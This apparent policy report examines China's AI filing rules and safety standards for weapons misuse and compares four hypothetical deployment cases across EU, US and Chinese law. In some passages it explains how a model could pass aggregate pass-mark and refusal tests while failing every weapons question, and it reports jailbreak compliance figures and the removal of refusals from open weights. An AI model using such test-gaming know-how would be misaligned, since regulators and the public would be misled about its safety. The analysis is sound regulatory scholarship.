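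The framework would still have less formal weight than an approved code under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, because no Chinese statute gives it a comparable effect in court. Its influence depends on how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) uses its discretion, which is considerable because companies need to satisfy the CAC when they file their services.

Wen said that regulators can use the framework in this way, but he did not say that they have, and he gave no example of a company that got into trouble over it. The framework's advice is also of little use for deciding whether a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests is good enough, although the CAC could easily tell if a developer had done nothing about weapons data.

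His point about trust is weaker for weapons than for issues such as privacy. Few customers choose a chatbot because it refuses questions about anthrax, and they have no safe way to check how well it refuses them.

### Have the weapons recommendations become binding?

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn the framework into binding standards quickly, and the labelling of AI-generated content gives this some support. TC260 called for labelling rules in version 1.0, and compulsory ones took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside a mandatory national standard. However, the CAC published a draft of those rules within a week of version 1.0, so both probably came from work already under way. The framework was a useful preview of the rules but may not have caused them.

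The weapons recommendations have not been incorporated into the main national rules on AI in the same way. They do not appear in the labelling rules or in the AI provision that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. That provision commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision but does not require developers to keep weapons data out of training. The 2023 Interim Measures predate the framework, so nothing in them can come from it. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard that companies use when filing, is formally only a recommendation.

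Chinese authorities have taken TC260's warnings about loss of control further. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, asking developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. AsiaOne reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. They are more specific than the framework, but they are still guidelines. Political support may explain part of the difference, since President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

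There are also practical reasons why labels became compulsory before weapons safeguards. An inspector can see at once whether a video has a label, but would need specialists to judge whether a developer had removed dangerous virology from trillions of words of training text. A precise public list of what to remove might help an attacker. Two years is also a short time to write a technical rule, so the slow progress doesn't mean the government has decided against one.

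### Planned laws and standards

In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to AsiaOne. Guo said in September that China would keep improving its laws, policies and ethical rules to prevent abuse. Neither official gave a timetable or said whether a new law would require safeguards against weapons misuse.

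The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan referred only to legislative work on the healthy development of AI. "Accelerating research" describes a stage before a formal draft, so it would be a mistake to assume that a comprehensive law is imminent.

New standards seem more likely to come first, because TC260 can write them without waiting for the legislature. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 asks government departments to improve the system of standards and calls for closer coordination with other countries on technical standards, including through the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV that users and security companies could develop association standards together, and that some of this work might lead to industry or national standards.

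Neither Wang nor Tang announced a standard for testing guardrails, though it is reasonable to expect one. Such a standard would fill the gap that Wang described and could include questions about pathogens and nerve agents.

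## How Chinese filing rules turn recommended standards into requirements

A Chinese company can legally ignore a recommended standard. But to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it normally has to assess the service's safety and file the service with the authorities, and TC260 wrote a recommended standard to support that process. This makes the safeguards in that standard hard to avoid. The current version does not mention weapons, so companies can easily neglect safeguards against weapons misuse.

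### What the Interim Measures require

The binding rules behind the filing process are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. According to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they have applied since 15 August 2023 to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the mainland public, including through an API. They bind the service provider even if it did not train the model.

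Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the content to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is using the service illegally, it must respond, for example with a warning or a suspension, and report that too. A company that noticed a customer using its chatbot to make a nerve agent would therefore have a clear duty to act. But the duty starts when the company discovers the misuse, and Article 14 doesn't specify how hard it has to look.

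Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, whether or not the provider has discovered anything. The Measures don't define the phrase, but a 2018 regulation on security assessments applies it broadly to forums, chat groups, short videos and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat). Most public chatbots probably qualify.

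A service's influence on public opinion is a poor measure of how much it could help someone make a weapon. A model that plans chemical syntheses for a few hundred customers might help a poisoner far more than a popular storytelling app would, but its provider is less likely to have to file it.

The draft Measures required providers to apply for the assessment before offering a service (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 of the final Measures does not specify this timing, but in practice, regulators expect the assessment to come first. When the CAC published a set of enforcement cases in September 2026, it listed launching a new technology without an assessment among the violations it had punished.

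### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

China has two procedures called filing. The older one, algorithm filing, began with rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered media, extended it in January 2023. According to the law firm Han Kun, the 2022 rules cover systems that generate content, rank search results or choose videos, and the 2023 rules require filings from companies that provide technical support as well as those that run the service. The provider must submit a description of the algorithm and its use, with a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch. The filing mainly discloses what the algorithm is for.

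Generative AI service filing is more demanding than algorithm filing. It developed under the Interim Measures, although Article 17 mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing. The provider applies through its local cyberspace office and submits an assessment of its training data, the model's answers and its precautions. A public chatbot may need both filings, but the service filing matters more for weapons safeguards because it involves testing the model's answers.

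An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can register with the local office, which is a lighter procedure. Apps already online must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals were up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In September and October alone, 133 services completed filing. With so many services, the authorities would struggle to have biology specialists examine each one, and most services probably don't need that review.

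### How a voluntary standard enters the process

Article 17 requires an assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" but doesn't name a standard. TC260 filled the gap with a technical document, TC260-003, dated 29 February 2024. SESEC describes it as the yardstick for the Article 17 assessment. It says TC260 chose a technical document because companies urgently needed guidance and developing a standard would have taken longer.

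The document in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) calls for providers to assess their services against its requirements when they file and to submit the report. A provider may run the assessment itself or hire an outside body. For each requirement, the assessment records whether the service conforms and includes evidence. If the assessment is done in-house, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report, although one person may sign in two capacities.

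A company that uses a different measure can explain why it is equally effective. The overall result can also be partial compliance, and the document doesn't specify what the authorities should do in that case. The regulator therefore keeps a good deal of discretion.

GB/T 45654-2025, the successor to TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025. The prefix GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which companies may choose to follow, while GB alone marks a mandatory one (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024). According to its introduction, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the new standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. The drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and leading companies that would later be tested against the standard, among them Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek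 and MiniMax.

The Interim Measures require the assessment, and the authorities decide whether to accept the result. The standard describes how to do the assessment but is not formally compulsory. A company could use another method, but it would have to persuade officials who already have a detailed official checklist, and few companies would take that risk with a product launch.

The Chinese standard gets its force from the regulator's control of the filing list, unlike Britain's approved codes on health and safety. This can make it more effective than a British code, because a company needs the filing before it can operate normally, but it is also less predictable. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

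### The sentence on weapons that disappeared

The 2024 document mentioned weapons once, in its general provisions, where TC260 told providers to focus on security risks such as the use of generative AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons". In the same sentence, TC260 urged caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The document did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

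GB/T 45654-2025 has no such sentence and does not contain the words "malware" or "weapons". The two documents are otherwise very similar, including on the points most relevant to misuse.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Technical document | Recommended national standard |
| Weapons and malware | One sentence in the general provisions | Not mentioned |
| List of 31 risks | Normative appendix | Appendix "for reference" |
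| Pass mark for generated content | 90% | 90% |
| Refusal rate for questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| Service built on another company's model | That model must be filed | No such requirement |
| User who keeps entering illegal content | Suspension or similar measures after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the limit |

Dropping the sentence probably changed less than it seems to, because it was in chapter 4 of TC260-003 and the compulsory part of the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore have reported that it fully met the requirements without testing any questions about weapons. It would not have followed TC260's advice, but it would not have had to say so in its report.

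The sentence was still useful as a warning, because after a disaster the CAC could have pointed out that the document every applicant used included an instruction to watch for biological and chemical weapons. The CAC can now cite the AI Safety Governance Framework for the same purpose, but the framework is not part of the filing assessment.

One plausible reason for the change is that GB/T 45654-2025 pairs its requirements with an evaluation method and an expected result, and an instruction to "focus on" a danger doesn't fit that format. TC260 could have written a testable requirement instead, such as requiring the model to refuse every question in a set about nerve agents, but it did not.

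TC260-003 required companies that built services on someone else's model to use a filed one. Geopolitechs reported that the May 2024 draft dropped this rule after industry criticism, so companies could fine-tune foreign open models such as Llama 3. The final standard does not restore the rule. A company can therefore start from an open model that someone has modified to remove its refusals, and only the assessment of the finished service would reveal the problem.

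### Whether the general categories cover weapons

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first eight, which include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, concern what it calls the core socialist values. The others are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven violations of other people's rights, and two problems of accuracy and reliability in sensitive services. The list does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks.

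"Promotion of terrorism or extremism" looks like the closest match, but it fits badly because promotion normally means praise or encouragement. It would cover a leaflet calling for a gas attack, but not a dry explanation of how to synthesise the gas. A regulator might argue that giving the explanation to a self-declared terrorist is a form of promotion, but most people who want such help won't state their purpose.

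A better basis is the last item in the first group, "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". China's Cybersecurity Law has long banned publishing information online about making prohibited or controlled items, and supplying programs designed for breaking into networks. A complete recipe for a nerve agent or a working piece of malware would very likely be prohibited content. "Endangering national security" could also cover both.

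The categories cover finished instructions fairly well, but they cover expert troubleshooting poorly because it is harder to classify. For example, a user might ask why a virus culture keeps dying, and the model might suggest a different growth medium. This is ordinary laboratory science, and no general ban on prohibited content obviously applies to it.

The rules on training data have the same limitation. Providers must filter out "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. They may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is of this kind. A virology journal would pass easily, so a developer could meet the standard while training on the material the framework recommends leaving out.

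Even where the categories cover weapons, providers do not have to test for them. A provider must write at least 50 test questions on "other prohibited content", but all 50 could be about gambling and illegal drugs.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

Before testing, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Under the recommended methods, it should include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20), so in a bank of 2,000 the provider can choose which of the listed risks the remaining 870 cover.

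Testers then measure the "qualified rate", the share of answers that contain none of the 31 risks. It must be at least 90%. No individual risk has its own threshold.

Take a provider that is more careful than the standard requires and devotes 50 of its 2,000 questions to weapons. Its model gives dangerous instructions in reply to all 50 and handles the other 1,950 perfectly. Across the whole bank, it would score

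1,950 ÷ 2,000 = 97.5%.

The model would pass comfortably despite failing every question about weapons.

Testers draw a random sample of at least 1,000 questions from the bank for people to judge, and another of at least 1,000 for automated checks with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. The model must score at least 90% on each. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of the weapons questions on average, so a model that got them all wrong would again score 97.5%. Even if all 50 ended up in the same sample, it would score 95%. The model could fail on weapons answers alone only if they made up more than a tenth of the sample, which would normally require over 200 weapons questions in the bank.

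A single pass mark makes sense when harm adds up across many answers. If a chatbot insults people from one province in 2% of its replies, halving the rate roughly halves the harm. One correct set of instructions for a pathogen could do more harm than thousands of insults, but the standard gives it the same weight as a single insult. TC260 could fix this without raising the overall pass mark by setting a separate, much stricter one for a few catastrophic subjects.

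The standard is stricter in practice than the 90% mark suggests, because the mark applies to the model's output before filtering. A service that scored 90% could block many of the failing answers with an output filter. Providers must also monitor what users type and have a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content. Officials can examine a service themselves, since Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and give technical help during inspections. An official who asked about nerve agents could find a weakness that the company's own questions had missed.

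### The separate refusal test

The standard has another test for questions that a model should refuse. The provider writes at least 500 of these questions, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. Testers draw at least 300 at random, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them, so it can answer up to 15 in a sample of 300 and still pass.

This is stricter but has the same flaw. If all 20 questions on "other prohibited content" were about weapons, and the model answered every one while refusing the other 480, its refusal rate across the bank would be 96%. A sample of 300 would contain 12 of the 20 on average. The model would fail only if the sample contained 16 or more, which would happen about one time in 20.

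The recommended methods don't require testers to disguise any of these questions, so a model could pass by refusing blunt requests and still comply when jailbroken. In September 2025, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the evaluation. This is only indirect evidence about filed services, because the figure is not specific to weapons, a Chinese chatbot may have filters that the model lacks, and R1-0528 dates from before the new standard took effect.

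To check for excessive caution, testers also ask the model at least 300 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. The questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age and health, but they need not cover chemistry or biology as such. A provider could therefore make its model refuse most questions about pathogens with little risk of failing the test, although the model would be less useful to students and vaccine researchers.

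### Who falls outside filing

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer can therefore train a model with serious biological capabilities and use it internally without filing it. Unlike the EU AI Act, the Measures also don't require developers to protect model weights. China's general laws on network and data security still apply to the developer's computers, but they don't specifically address the risk that someone could steal the model and use it to make a weapon.

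Article 17 requires a filing only for services offered to the public that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The provider of a narrow technical tool might therefore not need to file, but would still have the duties in Article 14.

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they also appear not to cover a Chinese company that offers a model only to customers abroad. They probably don't cover a developer that publishes model weights without running a service either. Anyone who downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot in China has to consider filing, but someone who runs the model at home does not, even though this is one of the easiest ways to misuse a model.

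The Measures also cover foreign services that serve the mainland public, but the CAC can't easily inspect or penalise a company with no presence in China. Article 20 instead lets the CAC have other bodies take technical measures against a service that breaks the rules, which usually means blocking it.

### Penalties

The Interim Measures have few penalties of their own. Article 21 refers regulators to penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws set no penalty for a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Police and prosecutors can act if the conduct also violates public security rules or criminal law.

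Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the Cybersecurity Law's fines and widened its reach over conduct abroad (Library of Congress' *China*, 2026). The maximum fine is now RMB 10 million, or about $1.4 million (Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*), for violations with especially grave consequences. A company might face a fine of that size if it let its chatbot distribute prohibited weapons instructions and an attack followed, but would be unlikely to face one merely for failing to file.

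Even the maximum fine is modest for a large developer. For a company of that size, it is close to California's $1 million per violation and far below the EU's 3% of turnover. Suspension is a much greater threat because a chatbot taken offline immediately loses its users to competitors. The authorities can also order a suspension without proving that anyone was hurt.

Distributors also push companies to file. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that Huawei introduced a special check of generative AI filings in its app store during a CAC campaign in 2026. A company without a filing can therefore lose access to customers before a regulator notices it.

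### Enforcement in 2026

The CAC launched that campaign at the end of April, and it was due to last four months. It examined, among other things, whether large models had complied with registration rules and had adequate safety reviews (Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026)). In the first phase, which ended by early July, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. They also removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules. The published total doesn't show how many of the products had failed to file, because the campaign also covered weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels.

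The second phase focused on content. By early September, authorities had removed over 5.61 million items and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The listed targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors.

Two of the ten cases that the CAC published on 15 September involved skipped security assessments. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models through their APIs, but had not carried out an assessment. The local office warned the company, ordered it to correct this and told it to deal strictly with the people responsible, but did not fine it. In Sichuan, the authorities ordered a mini-program that generated text and images offline because it had neither the required labels nor an assessment.

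The Jiangsu case matters to the many businesses that resell access to other companies' models. HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, concludes that these businesses can't assume the model's developer carries all the legal obligations, although not every product that calls an API will need its own assessment. Giving resellers some of the obligations helps prevent misuse, because a reseller may remove the developer's account checks or combine customers' requests so that the developer can't tell who sent them.

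None of the ten cases involved help with weapons. The CAC chose them as typical examples across cybersecurity, data protection and AI, so they are weak evidence of how it handles more sensitive cases, which it might prefer not to publicise. The published result closest to weapons misuse is in the campaign's July announcement, which praised MiniMax for promptly identifying and blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. MiniMax helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, but the standard doesn't mention viruses or phishing software.

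## Four test cases under the three systems

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the European and the American thresholds. The company then runs a trial in which people who have never studied biology attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a dangerous virus. Those who have the model get much further than those who have only the internet, and the company records the result. The model is new in December 2026, so the EU's grace period for older models doesn't apply.

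The table shows how each system would treat four things the company might do. In the first three cases, the company has also published a thin safety framework that promises to test for biological risk and "consider" safeguards; in the fourth, its policy is strict. The entries for New York and Illinois describe the law once their framework duties have started, in January 2027 and January 2028 respectively.

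| | 1. Sells access | 2. Publishes the weights | 3. Uses it only internally | 4. Quietly drops its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Unlawful: Article 55(1)(b) | Unlawful: Article 55(1)(b) | Arguably unlawful: Article 2(1)(a), read with recital 97 | Unlawful if the remaining safeguards are inadequate: Article 55(1)(b) |
| California | Arguably unlawful: section 22757.12(a) | Arguably unlawful: section 22757.12(a) | Lawful if the company reports its assessments: section 22757.12(d) | Unlawful: section 22757.15(a) |
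| New York | Arguably unlawful: section 1421 | Arguably unlawful: section 1421 | As in California, if the model is in New York: section 1425 | Unlawful: sections 1421 and 1427 |
| Illinois | Arguably unlawful: SB 315's framework duty | Arguably unlawful: SB 315's framework duty | Lawful if the company reports its assessments: SB 315 | Unlawful: SB 315's framework duty |
| US federal law | Lawful: no statute requires safeguards | Lawful: no statute requires safeguards | Lawful: no statute requires safeguards | Arguably unlawful: section 5 of the FTC Act |
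| China | Unlawful without an assessment (Article 17); arguably unlawful with one (Article 14) | Probably lawful: Article 2 of the Interim Measures | Lawful: Article 2 of the Interim Measures | Arguably unlawful: Articles 14 and 17 |

Two of the five questions, whether the rules name biological weapons and how authorities can check compliance, have much the same answers in every case. The US state laws name biological weapons in their definition of catastrophic risk, the EU names them only in a recital, and China's filing rules don't name them. The AI Office can test a model that the Act covers, and the CAC can inspect a public service. The US states depend mostly on what companies and their employees report, and no federal agency can test a closed model without the company's consent.

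### Case 1: selling access with no added safeguards

This is unlawful in the EU. The company has a provider's obligations because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat first offering a model through an API or a chatbot website as placing it on the market. The company had to reduce the risk and did nothing. Even a token effort might not have been enough, since the guidelines call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate". The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission could fine this company up to $60 million, and the trial record would make it hard for the company to argue that its failure was neither intentional nor negligent.

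Promising to add a filter later would not take the model out of the systemic-risk class, because the European Commission does not exempt models on the basis of existing or planned safeguards. The company could instead refuse European business. If it clearly ruled out any use in the Union, and another firm built the model into a product and sold it there, the Commission would regard the second firm as the provider. That firm would then have the duty to reduce the risk, though it might know nothing about the trial.

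Whether California law allows the sale depends on the company's framework. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the time it launches the model. The company would therefore have to disclose that the model helps novices towards a biological weapon, although it could redact details to protect public safety. If its framework promised a specific safeguard after such a result, selling the model without it would plainly break the law.

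In this framework, the company promises only to consider safeguards, so the attorney general could again argue that it isn't a real framework. The company would probably win, but the state's case is stronger than it would be if the tests had found nothing.

The company might also deny that the risk is catastrophic in the legal sense. The definition requires "expert-level assistance", and a model could help a novice considerably just by explaining a textbook. Specialists could largely settle this by judging from the trial transcripts whether the answers needed an expert's knowledge.

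New York's law leads to much the same result. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules. A rule on what frameworks must contain about biological weapons might make an arguable breach clear. In Illinois, the auditor would probably report that the company had followed its framework, even though the framework was thin. A first violation would cost at most $1 million in any of the three states.

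Federal law doesn't require the company to add safeguards, so the sale is lawful. The closest criminal provision, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, covers distributing information on how to make weapons of mass destruction. It applies only if the distributor intends the information to further a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it that way. A company that sells to strangers doesn't meet this test unless, for example, its staff read a customer's plans and leave the account open. Victims could still sue for negligence after an attack.

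In China, offering the model to the public as a chatbot without a security assessment would breach Article 17 of the Interim Measures. A model with no refusals would also do badly in the assessment, because the filing standard, in CSET's translation, requires it to refuse questions that "obviously induce" illegal content. But the company could pass by adding refusals on politics and pornography, without adding any on biology.

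The company would then face a dispute over Article 14, which requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it. If the article covers content discovered during a trial, the company must retrain the model before launch. But the article may cover only what a live service produces for its users. The outcome would also depend on the transcripts, because complete instructions for making a virus are probably prohibited content, but advice on a failing cell culture may not be. The authorities could suspend the service if they took the stricter view.

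### Case 2: publishing the weights

In the EU, uploading the weights for public download counts as placing the model on the market, and the exception for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. If the company adds no safeguards, it commits the same breach as in the first case. A licence clause banning use in Europe probably wouldn't help the company if Europeans could still download the weights.

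The outcome is less clear if the company first trains the model to refuse dangerous questions. Whether that is adequate depends on how easily people can remove the refusals. The company could check by having testers remove them and then repeating the novice trial. If the novices did as well as before, the company could hardly claim to have reduced the risk much.

Someone who removes the model's refusals will usually have no duty under the Act. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. But the threshold is only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under that test, someone who published a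 copy without refusals might become its provider, depending on how much more help the altered model gives.

California treats publishing a model like selling it. The California Legislature defined "deploy" to include giving third parties a model for "use, modification, copying", so the company must publish the same report and can make the same argument about its framework. Some of its duties become lighter. The framework must cover protecting unreleased weights from theft, but that duty no longer applies once anyone can download them. The company must report harm within 15 days of discovering it, but it has no logs from other people's computers and might learn of an attack from the news. The penalty clause provides for monetary penalties but not a recall. The New York and Illinois laws share this template, so they don't treat publication more strictly.

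Publication is also lawful under federal law. The government's testing centre could examine the model without the company's permission, but could not make the company take it down.

In China, the filing standard describes a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A file for download is not an interface, so the Interim Measures probably don't apply, although the "etc." leaves officials some room to disagree. If the company also ran a public demonstration of the model, that service could need an assessment, but the download still might not. The authorities removed nine open-source datasets in 2026, so they don't regard openness as a defence. However, an official can identify illegal passages by reading a dataset, which is not possible with model weights.

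### Case 3: using the model only inside the company

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It is an open question whether the EU's duties apply during such a period.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not apply to a model that a company keeps to itself. The IAPP commentary states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and Article 2(1)(a) supports this. It covers companies that put AI *systems* into service, but it mentions general-purpose *models* only where a company places them on the market. A company that supplies its model to nobody has not done so.

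Pistillo argues for a broader reading. Under the EU AI Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to others or "for own use in the Union". A model normally has to be part of a system, with an interface and access to tools, to be useful to staff. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service.

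The recital then exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", which the European Commission takes to mean that they cannot use the exemption.

The broad reading's weak point is its heavy reliance on a recital, which cannot override an article. Pistillo replies that a recital may still clarify what "placing on the market" means. Under the narrow reading, the Act could cover a weak AI system used inside a company but not the company's most capable model. That odd result is a good argument that the legislature wanted the broad reading, but the narrow reading fits the wording of Article 2 better. A court could reasonably choose either.

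If the broad reading is right, the research exclusions would not help the company much. Pistillo thinks that the exclusion for testing before release ends when a company starts using the model for its own work. The exclusion for scientific research covers only models built and used for nothing else. To separate science from product development, Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which defines scientific research as work done in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to study how neural networks work would be exempt, but one that helps to build the company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that scale is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is clearly used for science.

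Knowing where the staff are and what they use the model for would settle many cases. If researchers in San Francisco only run tests on it, the Act doesn't apply under either reading. If engineers in Dublin use it to run a service for customers, the Commission's guidelines treat it as placed on the market. The dispute matters most for uses in between, such as engineers in Dublin using the model to write code for its successor.

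Even on the broad reading, the company might be complying, because keeping a model in-house is a strong safeguard against novices. The remaining dangers are theft and a malicious employee, so the AI Office would have more reason to ask about weight security and staff access than about output filters. A company that has signed the Code of Practice has agreed to assess internal use anyway.

California's law avoids most of this dispute because it expressly covers internal use. The company may use the model if its framework addresses the risk and the company sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company might argue that it has nothing to send because the trial measured what novices could do and its staff are not novices. That argument would fail if the write-up also considered theft or misuse by employees.

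The public would not see the summary. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. This leaves a gap in the third case, where hardly anyone outside the company knows what the model can do. A biologist hired on contract to run the novice trial would have no protection under the law for reporting the result.

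New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A model that the company built in California and nobody uses in New York would therefore fall outside it. If staff in Manhattan used the model on servers in Texas, lawyers could argue over whether it was "operating" in New York. Illinois would require the same kind of report as California.

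US federal law and China's Interim Measures do not regulate internal use. Neither requires the company to assess the model or report the trial's results to anyone.

### Case 4: quietly abandoning a strict policy

In this case, the company promises in its framework to filter every answer about pathogens. The model goes on sale with the filter running. Some months later, the company switches the filter off to save computing power and tells nobody.

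California has its strongest case here, because section 22757.15(a) penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If the developer later said it was following the framework, that would be another violation.

The result is less certain if the promise was in a blog post rather than the framework. The state would then have to prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the company could reply that the post was true when it was written. That defense would fail if the company repeated the claim after switching off the filter, for instance in the next model's system card. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, ten times the final figure.

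New York and Illinois would reach the same result, but Illinois is the most likely to discover a discrepancy between the company's framework and its conduct, because an outside auditor will compare the two every year.

In the EU, the AI Office would have to assess whether the remaining safeguards were adequate, because breaking a published policy is not in itself an infringement. The company would have complied with Article 55 if the model's own refusals still stopped novices from getting help, but not if a new trial without the filter went as badly as the original one. A company that had signed the Code would also have departed from its commitments, which would make it harder to rely on the Code as evidence of compliance. If the company told the Office in a formal reply that the filter was running, the Commission could fine it for that answer alone.

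Only this case of the four involves a plausible federal violation, a deceptive practice under section 5 of the FTC Act. A sales brochure that listed the filter as a reason to buy would be the best evidence that the promise mattered to customers.

In China, the Interim Measures don't require a company to follow its own published policy, so much depends on whether the company included the filter in the safety assessment it filed. If it did, its service now differs from the one officials accepted, and they could reasonably demand a new assessment. If the filter appeared only on the company's website, the authorities would have to rely on Article 14, as in the first case.

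### If the company or the model is small

If a start-up with revenue of €50 million trained the same model, its duties in the EU would be the same, and the maximum fine would be €15 million, which is 30% of its revenue.

In California, the start-up would not need a framework. It could sell the model, publish the weights or use the model internally without safeguards, provided it published basic facts before any release. In the fourth case it might mislead people about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers. The attorney general might instead sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The start-up would respond that the legislature deliberately exempted small companies. It would lose both that argument and its exemption if a large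 company controlled it, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

New York and Illinois distinguish between large and small developers in the same way. The FTC Act and China's Interim Measures have no exemption for small companies, so the results under them stay the same.

If the original $2 billion company trained a smaller model, using only 5 × 10^25 operations, Article 55 would still apply, but none of the three state laws would. The company could then drop a strict weapons policy without announcing it and would not breach those state laws. New York's original law would have covered even fewer models, because it also required training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

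At 5 × 10^24 operations, the model would also fall below the EU's threshold. The company would normally have no duty under Article 55 until the Commission designated the model and notified the company, so any earlier sales without safeguards would be lawful.

The company could also contest the designation. The class is for models with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and a small model might excel at virology but not at much else. The European Commission could reply that a model which helps novices start an epidemic has an equivalent impact. Running the novice trial on the leading models too would help settle this. But the Commission expects the bar to rise as the leading models improve, so the same small model might qualify one year and not the next, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

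The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Until then, the whistleblower rules are the only part of SB 53 that covers smaller models, and only if the employer has also trained a frontier model. A safety employee who reported that one of the company's smaller models helped novices make a virus could be protected from retaliation, but SB 53 would not require the company to do anything about the model.
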